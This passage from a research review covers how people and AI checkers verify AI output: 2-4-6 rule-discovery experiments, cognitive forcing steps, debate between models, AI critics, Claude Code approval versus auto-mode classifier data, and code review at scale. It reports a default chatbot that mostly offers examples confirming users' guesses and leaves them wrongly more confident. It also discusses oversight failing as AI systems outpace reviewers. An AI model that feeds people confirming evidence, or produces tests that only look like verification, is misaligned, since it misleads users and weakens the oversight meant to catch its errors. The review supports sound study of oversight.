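Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction with 557 people. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants saw 2-4-6, told a chatbot what they thought the rule was, and rated how likely they were to be right. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, then gave them a new triple that fitted the rule. They guessed again, saw another triple and made a final guess. Unlike Wason's participants, they did not choose any triples.

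The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. The table shows four of the five.

| How the AI chose its triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

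The default chatbot produced much the same results as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. About 94% of its users failed to find the rule, yet on average they ended up more confident than they began. The fifth group's chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but none about which triples to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery alone did not lower the discovery rate below that of the default chatbot.

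The clearest result in the table is the gap between the default chatbot and random triples. The evidence that reviewers should ask an AI for counterexamples is weaker. The difference between contradicting and fitting triples, 14.1% against 8.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the one that contradicted people (p = 0.043), but this was in a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction.

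Random triples may have worked better than contradictions because they were unrelated to what the person had said. If someone guesses "increases by two", the chatbot can contradict her with 2-8-14. She gives up that guess but can still believe that the numbers must go up, or that the gaps between them must be equal. A random triple such as 40-6-18 rules out all three ideas at once. In Navarro and Perfors's terms, it eliminates more of the remaining rules. Branchini and colleagues' training had a similar advantage because it led people to vary properties they had not thought to question.

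More people dropped out of some groups than others. In the random group, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. People who were confused may have been the most likely to leave, which would make the random triples look more helpful than they were. Dropout is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if 16% of the random group also gave no final guess and would all have failed, about 25% would still have found the rule.

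The researchers had planned to exclude everyone with incomplete data, but instead used a language model to recover partial answers, partly to reduce these differences. They also used one to decide which final guesses were correct.

The task was short and had low stakes, and people had only two new triples to learn from. The experiment doesn't show why the default chatbot chose the triples it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on human ratings may reward agreement, or that a model may treat a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. The second problem would be easier to fix, since the user could ask for something other than fitting examples.

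The argument also applies to reviewing an AI's proposals if the reviewer lets the AI choose the evidence too. If Ruth asks for five examples that show the date function working, the AI can give her five periods in March, and all five counts will be right. She would have received similar examples if the function were faulty, so these are almost no evidence that it works, and even dates picked at random would be better.

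### The effect of stated competence on which tests people choose

None of the experiments described so far shows how a reviewer's belief that an AI is capable relates to the kind of test she chooses. Butera and colleagues varied the competence of human partners and recorded whether people used positive or negative tests. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was, but measured time, clicks and decisions rather than the kind of test they chose. Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people opened but told everyone the same thing about the chatbot, and Batista and Griffiths did not let participants choose their tests.

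The table in Blanchard and colleagues' review doesn't list any of the 18 studies as classifying people's checks by whether they could confirm or refute the AI's answer. It lists one study, by He and colleagues, that relates reliance on wrong AI outputs to perceived expertise, but the outcome is whether people relied on those outputs rather than how they checked them.

The missing step matters because different behaviours could produce the same rate of accepted errors. People who believe an AI is an expert might check its answers less often, or they might check as often as before but search for "Venezuela plant species" instead of "countries ranked by plant species". A company could address the first problem by requiring reviewers to open a source, but this would do nothing about the second.

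To study both, an experimenter could tell some people that a chatbot is highly capable and others that it is mediocre, then log their searches as in the browser experiment. Participants would write their own search terms, and the experimenter would record whether each search named the chatbot's answer, a rival answer or neither. The questions would need clear answers in reliable sources, so that a well-chosen search could expose an error.

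## Trials of ways to make reviewers look for errors

A remedy that makes a reviewer reject more of an AI's wrong outputs may improve her ability to find errors or just make her more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which tested several designs of AI assistance with 290 people, separates these effects with two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of wrong outputs a reviewer rejects and F the share of correct outputs she rejects. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28.

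sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means a reviewer is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, while a lower c means she is more willing to reject any output, correct or not.

Suppose Ruth rejects 30% of faulty functions and 10% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 0.76. After a warning about AI mistakes, she rejects 50% of the faulty functions and 22% of the correct ones. Her d′ is now 0.77, so the warning has made her more likely to reject any function but almost no better at telling faulty ones from correct ones. If she had rejected 50% of the faulty functions and still only 10% of the correct ones, her d′ would have risen to 1.28.

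### Making people stop before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts someone about to accept a suggestion and makes them think about the problem themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

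The best-known test with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca and colleagues analysed the choices of 199 people who were trying to make meals healthier. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate and chose something to replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others met one of three forcing steps:

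- They made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
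| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps helped people find the right answer, rather than only making them suspicious of the AI. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who rejected its suggestion but picked another wrong ingredient hardly changed (27% without a forcing step and 26% with one), so the drop in people following the AI was mostly matched by a rise in correct answers.

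When the AI was right, people did worse with a forcing step. Judging from the averages, they picked the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% without one. By this rough calculation, forcing steps raised d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the losses on meals it got right almost cancelled out the gains on meals it got wrong. People working without AI did much better than either group on the meals the AI got wrong.

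The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting. It also doesn't show that people looked for counter-evidence. None of the steps asked them to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the experiment as requiring this.

The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their share of completely correct choices when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking may therefore benefit least from a forcing step.

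Later results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who like effortful thinking less. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people had to wait ten seconds after seeing a recommendation, but only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The wait improved their reliance on the AI and the accuracy of their decisions. When trust was below 5, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help.

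Extra time doesn't guarantee a better check. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer to wrong advice more often. A reviewer can spend the extra time looking for reasons to agree. A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 outputs also adds more than eight hours to a reviewer's work.

### Questions about the AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing steps with instructions on what to think about. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. For each task, participants saw an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which the draft repeated: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

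One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in including it. Participants could choose from suggested answers or write their own. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, which the researchers compared with the list of planted errors.

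People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. The assumptions group also rejected good work least often, although this difference could be chance. There is therefore no sign that the assumptions question caused general distrust, and it did not noticeably increase people's mental workload.

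The paper's adjusted analysis seems to contradict this. In that analysis, people who answered the question about assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people who answered no question (odds ratio 0.45). But the analysis ranks all four groups in the opposite order to the raw results, and it also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had mistakenly predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, it would support using the question about assumptions, even compared with no question. Without a correction from the researchers, the trial is weak evidence either way.

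Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, although it produced worse results. It may have done worse because it directs attention to the consequences of a step rather than to whether the step is right. Ruth could explain in detail what would happen if the date function failed and still not try a leap year. Neither question directs people to a step that the plan leaves out.

None of these trials required people to find evidence against an output before approving it. The closest evidence comes from the rule-discovery experiments. Practice in thinking of opposites helped people find the rule, but general advice to disprove their own ideas had mixed results.

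### Explanations, confidence ratings and sources

In the meal experiment, people who saw an explanation with each of the AI's suggestions still picked the right ingredient in only 8% of the meals the AI got wrong. Developers have often hoped that such explanations would help people spot an AI's mistakes. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones.

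It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This fits the earlier calculation of when a check is worth the effort. A reader can check a short sum in seconds, but if an AI explains a legal conclusion by citing a case she would have to read, checking may be no easier than reaching the conclusion herself.

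An explanation can also direct the reviewer towards positive tests. The AI could explain accurately why aspirin and amiodarone interact with warfarin, and the doctor could check both explanations without discovering that the AI had missed the interaction with fluconazole.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show people the AI's confidence. Some participants saw it as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain, and they did no better than people who saw only the explanation. A confidence of 60% gives a reviewer a reason to check the answer, but she still has to work out what to check.

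Access to sources may not be enough either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long GPT-4 answers and let them research the claims online. GPT-4 also gave one group guidance on how to research them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. This resembles the browser experiment, where people could find pages that supported the chatbot's mistake.

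### Arguments for both answers

A reviewer who sees only the case for the AI's answer may have trouble imagining what would count against it. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested whether it helps to read the case for each possible answer. They gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the language model was usually but not always right. Its direct answer was correct for three of each person's four questions.

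Participants first answered alone and then questioned the model as much as they liked. Before questioning it, half of them read an argument from the model for each answer. All received advice on cross-examining the model, such as asking for specific facts or presenting each answer as a separate true-or-false question.

| | No arguments | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
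| Average movement towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

Neither group did better by questioning the model than they would have by copying its direct answers, which were right 75% of the time. The four-point difference in accuracy between the groups was not significant. People who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

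Judging by the second row, the arguments mainly made people more cautious. Someone who started out thinking both answers equally likely would end up about 83% sure of the model's answer without the arguments and 74% sure with them. The arguments did not significantly change how well people distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score, which measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, was worse in the group that read the arguments.

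Some participants found errors by questioning the model. Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, combined information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer when the participant asked, so the participant did not have to detect a mistake.

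Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy works less well as AI systems become able to answer every question the reviewer can. The longer conversations may not have caused the mistakes, though, since people may have asked more about questions they found hard.

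### Evidence on several hypotheses

Tim Miller proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). Most systems make a recommendation and then explain it, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) summarises as "recommend and defend". In Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, the user chooses a hypothesis and the system gives evidence for and against it. The system can still rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend one.

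With this approach, a doctor choosing between two diagnoses would see the evidence for and against each. To tell them apart, she could look for a symptom that fits only one. If she were given a single recommendation, she would have to think of the rival diagnosis herself.

In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), Le and colleagues tested part of this proposal with 302 people who judged whether houses had low, medium or high prices. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third saw evidence for and against all three price ranges, with no prediction. The model was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

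| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence without the prediction | Evidence on every price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the model when it was wrong | 26% | 46% | 47% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Hiding the prediction made people disagree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Showing evidence for every price range reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about the same amount, but reduced agreement with correct predictions far less. The d′ figures are rough because they come from group averages. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that changing the presentation can improve judgment instead of just reducing agreement.

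The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with showing a prediction, showing evidence on every price range reduced agreement by 21 points when the model was wrong and by seven when it was right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, one wrong less than about 24% of the time, the evidence would lead them to reject more additional correct predictions than additional wrong ones. The error rate needed for a net benefit is higher than that, because someone who rejects one wrong price range can still choose another.

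The evidence came from the same model as the predictions, so it could be misleading too. For one expensive house, the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone in a follow-up group who considered evidence on all three price ranges still chose medium, the model's wrong answer.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no improvement in a test closer to Miller's proposal. The 375 participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. Those in the evaluative group could click one button for evidence that the person's income was above the median and another for evidence against. Other groups worked alone or received a recommendation, the evidence, or both.

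The average Brier score was 0.230 in the evaluative group, 0.200 for people working alone and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant, and they are no evidence that the evaluative design helped. People in the evaluative group took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people working alone. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round, and they usually clicked both buttons within a few seconds. Each participant made only four estimates, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

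Professional pilots are a better test for advice on urgent decisions. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots in a simulated flight had to decide where to land. In one scenario, the AI favoured Hanover, but pilots needed to consider the traffic there. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant only if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. One of eight pilots did this without AI, compared with six of eight who received AI recommendations. With two other designs of AI support, four of eight and three of eight did.

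These groups were very small, and only the increase with recommendations was statistically significant. But the measure is unusually informative because it records whether pilots considered the relevant information, so a pilot who checked the traffic and still chose Hanover did not count as over-reliant.

### AI critics

Another option is to have an AI look for errors and show them to the reviewer. An AI critic can read every line of a program or run hundreds of tests without getting tired. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research by Saunders and colleagues which found that as AI systems improve, they become better critics, but their own work also becomes harder to criticise. It isn't obvious which effect will be larger.

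*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) measured how many errors planted in papers AI reviewers could find. The best single model, GPT-5.5, found 71.6%. Together, the models found 83.3%, because they didn't all miss the same ones. Someone who combines several reviewers' findings also has to sort through all their false alarms.

People and AI critics also notice different things. In the same study, AI systems raised most of the technical issues, such as problems with experiments and formal mathematics, while human reviewers made more of the higher-level judgments. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals, includes several comments praising AI reviewers for checking the code. One scientist thought this was the only thing they had done better than the human reviewers. These are individual opinions, but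 a busy reviewer might skip checking the code.

An AI critic can find planted errors without helping a reviewer find them, because the reviewer still has to decide whether each criticism is right and may look only at the parts it criticizes. In a small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them agree on the paper's merits, or led them all to consider the same issues.

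A tool can also help people search for errors themselves. In *ExCritique* (2026), people who reviewed AI-written explanations with a visual tool found more problematic examples than people with a simpler tool, even in a short task. Counting the problematic examples people find measures detection more directly than an agreement rate does, but a useful tool would also need to avoid drawing attention to too many good examples.

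### Debate between models

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, since a debater might point out a flaw that the judge would not have found alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate between AIs in five experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as past US policy on supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, called *consultancy*, one AI argued for one statement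 and participants could question the AI.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person questions a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups vote after reading a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after a debate was significant (p = 0.028), but the first row probably overstates its size. People in that experiment started below 50%, so ignoring the debate and guessing would have raised their score by almost nine points on average. Their final score of 57.6% (53 of 92 people) isn't clearly better than guessing. The evidence is stronger with the addition of people from another experiment who read a debate before discussing it. About 61% of the combined group chose the right statement after reading the debate.

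People's confidence after a debate was also useful. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. A reviewer could accept those and send the rest, almost three-quarters of the cases, to an expert. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further, but voting was more accurate than individual judgment.

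Debate changes what evidence the judge sees and gives her a specific alternative to consider, but it doesn't make her run a test. If both debaters make false claims that she can't check, she has to decide which argument sounds better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, in which debate worked better than the other supervision methods they tested. However, every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its supervisor.

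A company might use a weaker AI as the judge to save time, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Because the same debates could help one judge and mislead another, anyone who uses an AI judge would need to test that model on questions with known answers.

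### Confirmation bias in an AI checker

A company that lets an AI choose the tests needs to know whether it chooses good ones. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a version of the 2-4-6 task. Three of the models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering, for a total of 11 set-ups.

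The models saw a triple of numbers that fitted a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, a model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed another triple, and received feedback on whether that triple fitted the rule. The researchers counted every triple that did not fit the model's guess (a negative test) as disconfirmatory, whatever result the model expected. This coding is reasonable for measuring negative tests, and most of the hidden rules were broad enough that negative tests could help discover them.

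All 11 set-ups ran more positive tests than negative ones. For example, about 12% of the tests Qwen3-32B ran in its reasoning mode were negative. Set-ups that ran more negative tests generally found more rules.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions based on research with people. One told the model to pick a property of its last triple and try a triple with the opposite property, as in Branchini and colleagues' training. The other, called "dual goal", asked for two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. The table shows average success rates, calculated from the results for each set-up.

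| | Ordinary instructions | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six set-ups with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five set-ups without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, applies only to the set-ups with reasoning, where the instructions increased both the success rate and the share of negative tests. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, thinking in opposites raised the share of negative tests from 12% to 35% and the success rate from 41% to 61%, but the model also wrote about 40% more text per turn. Without reasoning, asking for two rules made several models worse.

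A model can find more rules without running more negative tests. With ordinary instructions, Qwen3-32B found 33% of the rules without reasoning and 41% with it, even though the share of its tests that were negative fell from 33% to 12%. Reasoning may have helped the model interpret the results or think of better hypotheses.

The researchers also trained models on tests the models had chosen while thinking in opposites. The models then did better without being told to think that way, both at finding number rules and at working out which objects switch on a machine. A smaller model also became better at correcting its mathematics when told its first answer was wrong. On one set of competition problems, it solved 60% within six attempts, compared with 33% before the training. The gains for a larger model were not significant.

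This kind of bias matters because an AI checker can produce a long record of passed tests that looks like careful verification. If Ruth has an AI test the date function, she could ask it to list properties of the dates it has tried, such as "all in ordinary years", and then test dates without those properties.

The experiment covers only part of the checker's job, because the models tested their own guesses and might choose different tests for someone else's proposal, as people may do. An attempt counted as successful if the model stated the right rule in any round, even if it later gave a different one, so success doesn't show that the model could tell when its rule was right. The models are also older than current ones. However, the instructions are easy to try, and a company can see from the checker's log whether they change its tests.

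### Different tests or less agreement

Most of these trials with people recorded whether participants agreed with an AI, but not how they tested its answer. In the trials that recorded something about the checking, those results are less encouraging than the agreement rates.

| Remedy | What the trial recorded about the check | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing steps (Buçinca and colleagues) | Only the final choice | Fewer people followed wrong suggestions |
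| Questions about the plan (Ghosh and colleagues) | Written feedback on errors | No significant gain over asking no question |
| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Conversations with the model | People moved less towards the model's answer |
| Evidence on every price range (Le and colleagues) | Reasons that a separate group gave | People used the evidence more and agreed with fewer wrong predictions |
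| Evidence on request (Kornowicz) | Which evidence people opened | Most opened both sides, but estimates did not improve |
| Instructions for AI checkers (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Every test the model chose | Models with reasoning ran more negative tests and found more rules |

Only the trial in the last row directly shows a remedy changing which tests the checker picks, and that checker is an AI. The closest evidence for people comes from the training in opposites. Incentives and feedback made people more discerning in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but nobody recorded how they checked.

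The remedies also differ in whether they give the reviewer anything new to test. Ruth can spend a 30-second pause rerunning the example from the request. A rival answer is more useful, because she can look for dates on which the two answers differ. Reviewers can produce a rival answer themselves by committing to an answer first. If the doctor's own list of drugs that interact with warfarin includes fluconazole and the AI's list doesn't, she knows which drug to look up.

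But if she doesn't know about fluconazole, her list will have the same gap as the AI's. She would then need a system that gave her the evidence for and against an interaction for each of the five medicines, including the three the AI would have left out.

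## Review in working use, surveys and legal duties of oversight

In the trials of remedies, the experimenters knew which outputs were wrong, but records of real use seldom include that information.

### Approvals and interruptions

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each proposed action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

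Anthropic thinks many users approve requests by reflex. But it also says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and someone who examined each one carefully would approve nearly all of those too. The lower approval rate for plans doesn't show whether users are checking commands, because a user can reject a workable plan when she prefers a different one, but has little to disagree with in a routine command.

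The approval rate also depends on which requests users see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. If a user pre-approves only harmless commands, a larger share of the remaining requests will deserve a refusal. Her approval rate could then fall even though she checks no more carefully than before.

Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. Experienced users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval more often than new users do, and also interrupt it more. Anthropic notes that part of this shift may come from users changing a default setting to suit themselves. New users can stop an action by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Since 14 August, new sessions on several paid plans start in auto mode, in which a classifier, not the user, reviews each action. A session without manual approvals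 is therefore no longer evidence that the user chose to trust the tool.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew the right decision in advance. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The breakdown below follows from the published figures.

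| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the tester or auto mode could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The two tended to miss the same commands, so a person who checks what auto mode allows adds even less than one would expect from the 13.6% figure.

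Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the tool, so it has an interest in showing that the tool can work without manual approval. Its article gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment. Without that figure, the detection rates can't show which reviewer was better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

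Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real sessions. Among sessions that a safety system had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Questions and corrections in conversations

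Approvals show little about how people examine an AI's output, but their messages to the AI can show more. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, from one week in January 2026. An automated tool recorded whether users, for example, questioned Claude's reasoning or pointed out missing context.

About 12% of the conversations produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. The table compares these with the other conversations.

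| What users did | Difference when Claude made an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Asked for further refinements | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

Users therefore gave more direction when they wanted a finished product, but questioned the output less. The length of the conversations probably doesn't explain this, because users refined artifacts more often, and across the whole sample, people who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning.

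Users may question a polished document less because it looks as though it needs no checking. As Anthropic points out, they may also check it outside the conversation. Daniel, for example, would run his leap-year dates on his own computer, and the conversation would contain no trace of the test unless it failed. Someone who asks for a web page may also care more about its appearance than about facts. The fall in questioning during conversations is therefore weak evidence that users check less overall.

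People who know more about a task give Claude more to do per prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. An expert who wanted to read everything would have about five times as much to read per prompt as a novice.

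Sessions with users of at least intermediate expertise also reached what Anthropic calls verified success about twice as often as sessions with novices (28–33% compared with 15%). Better checking may be one reason, but the study can't show this because the expertise rating depends partly on what users ask Claude to verify and whether they correct it. A user who catches mistakes is therefore more likely to be rated as expert.

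The measure of success has a similar problem. It requires evidence such as passing tests or code the user has saved to the project. If Ruth ran the example from the request, got 30 and saved the faulty date function, her session could count as a verified success.

### Twice the output with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to code review when output grows. It analyses 196,212 *pull requests*, which are sets of changes that a developer proposes and others can review before they are merged into the main code. The pull requests came from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year.

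Active developers' average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The company's total volume more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The amount of human review rose, though these shares don't show it. The table applies the shares to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025. The figures are approximate.

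| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Without human review | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers approved or commented on more than twice as many pull requests as before, but nine times as many went through without a human approval or comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have checked the code, for example by running it and finding no fault.

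The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed fairly stable, and so did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. One interpretation is that the company had been doing more human review than it needed. If automated reviewers caught most errors and people concentrated on risky changes, people could review a smaller share of the code without letting more errors through, and trust in the AI would have been justified.

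Another interpretation is that more errors got through unnoticed. A developer can revert a faulty change only after someone discovers the fault. Suppose 5% of merged changes are faulty and people notice 40% of the faults soon enough to revert them, giving a revert rate of 2%. If the faulty share doubles to 10% but people notice only 20% of the faults, the revert rate is still 2%. Less attentive review could therefore raise the error rate without raising the revert rate.

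He and colleagues found some evidence for each interpretation. At April 2026 usage levels, developers made 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI, but 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The extra fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old ones, and nobody can tell which without records from the company's issue tracker. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is some evidence against a large increase in new faults. But this comparison covered only 7 or 14 days and couldn't link fixes to the files that needed them.

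The merge rate gradually fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that developers did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more of their own drafts.

Reviewer overload explains the change in review better than special trust in AI does. After the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive human review as others by the same developer in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers seem to have examined these changes at least as closely as other changes of similar size, but they had too many to examine. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the company attached the labels itself and may have used AI for safer changes.

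Studies of open-source software have mixed findings on how closely people review code written with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by a person working with an AI closed without explicit review. Among these pull requests, those from contributors who did not own the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied attracted more comments on average than people's, although agents' changes merged faster.

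The unit of measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that the number of review comments per line fell in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grew. A 200-line change with four comments has more comments than a 50-line change with two, but only half as many per line. A count can also mislead if it includes comments from automated reviewers, which wrote about half of the comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

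### What people say about their checking

Surveys can capture checks that these records miss, such as looking something up in a book. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 examples of using generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in themselves reported more.

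This finding fits the simulator studies, in which trust often went with less checking. But respondents reported both their confidence and their effort, at a single point in time. Someone who remembers a task as easy may say both that she trusted the AI and that she thought little. The survey also doesn't show how many errors anyone accepted, so the people who reported less thinking may have been right to think less.

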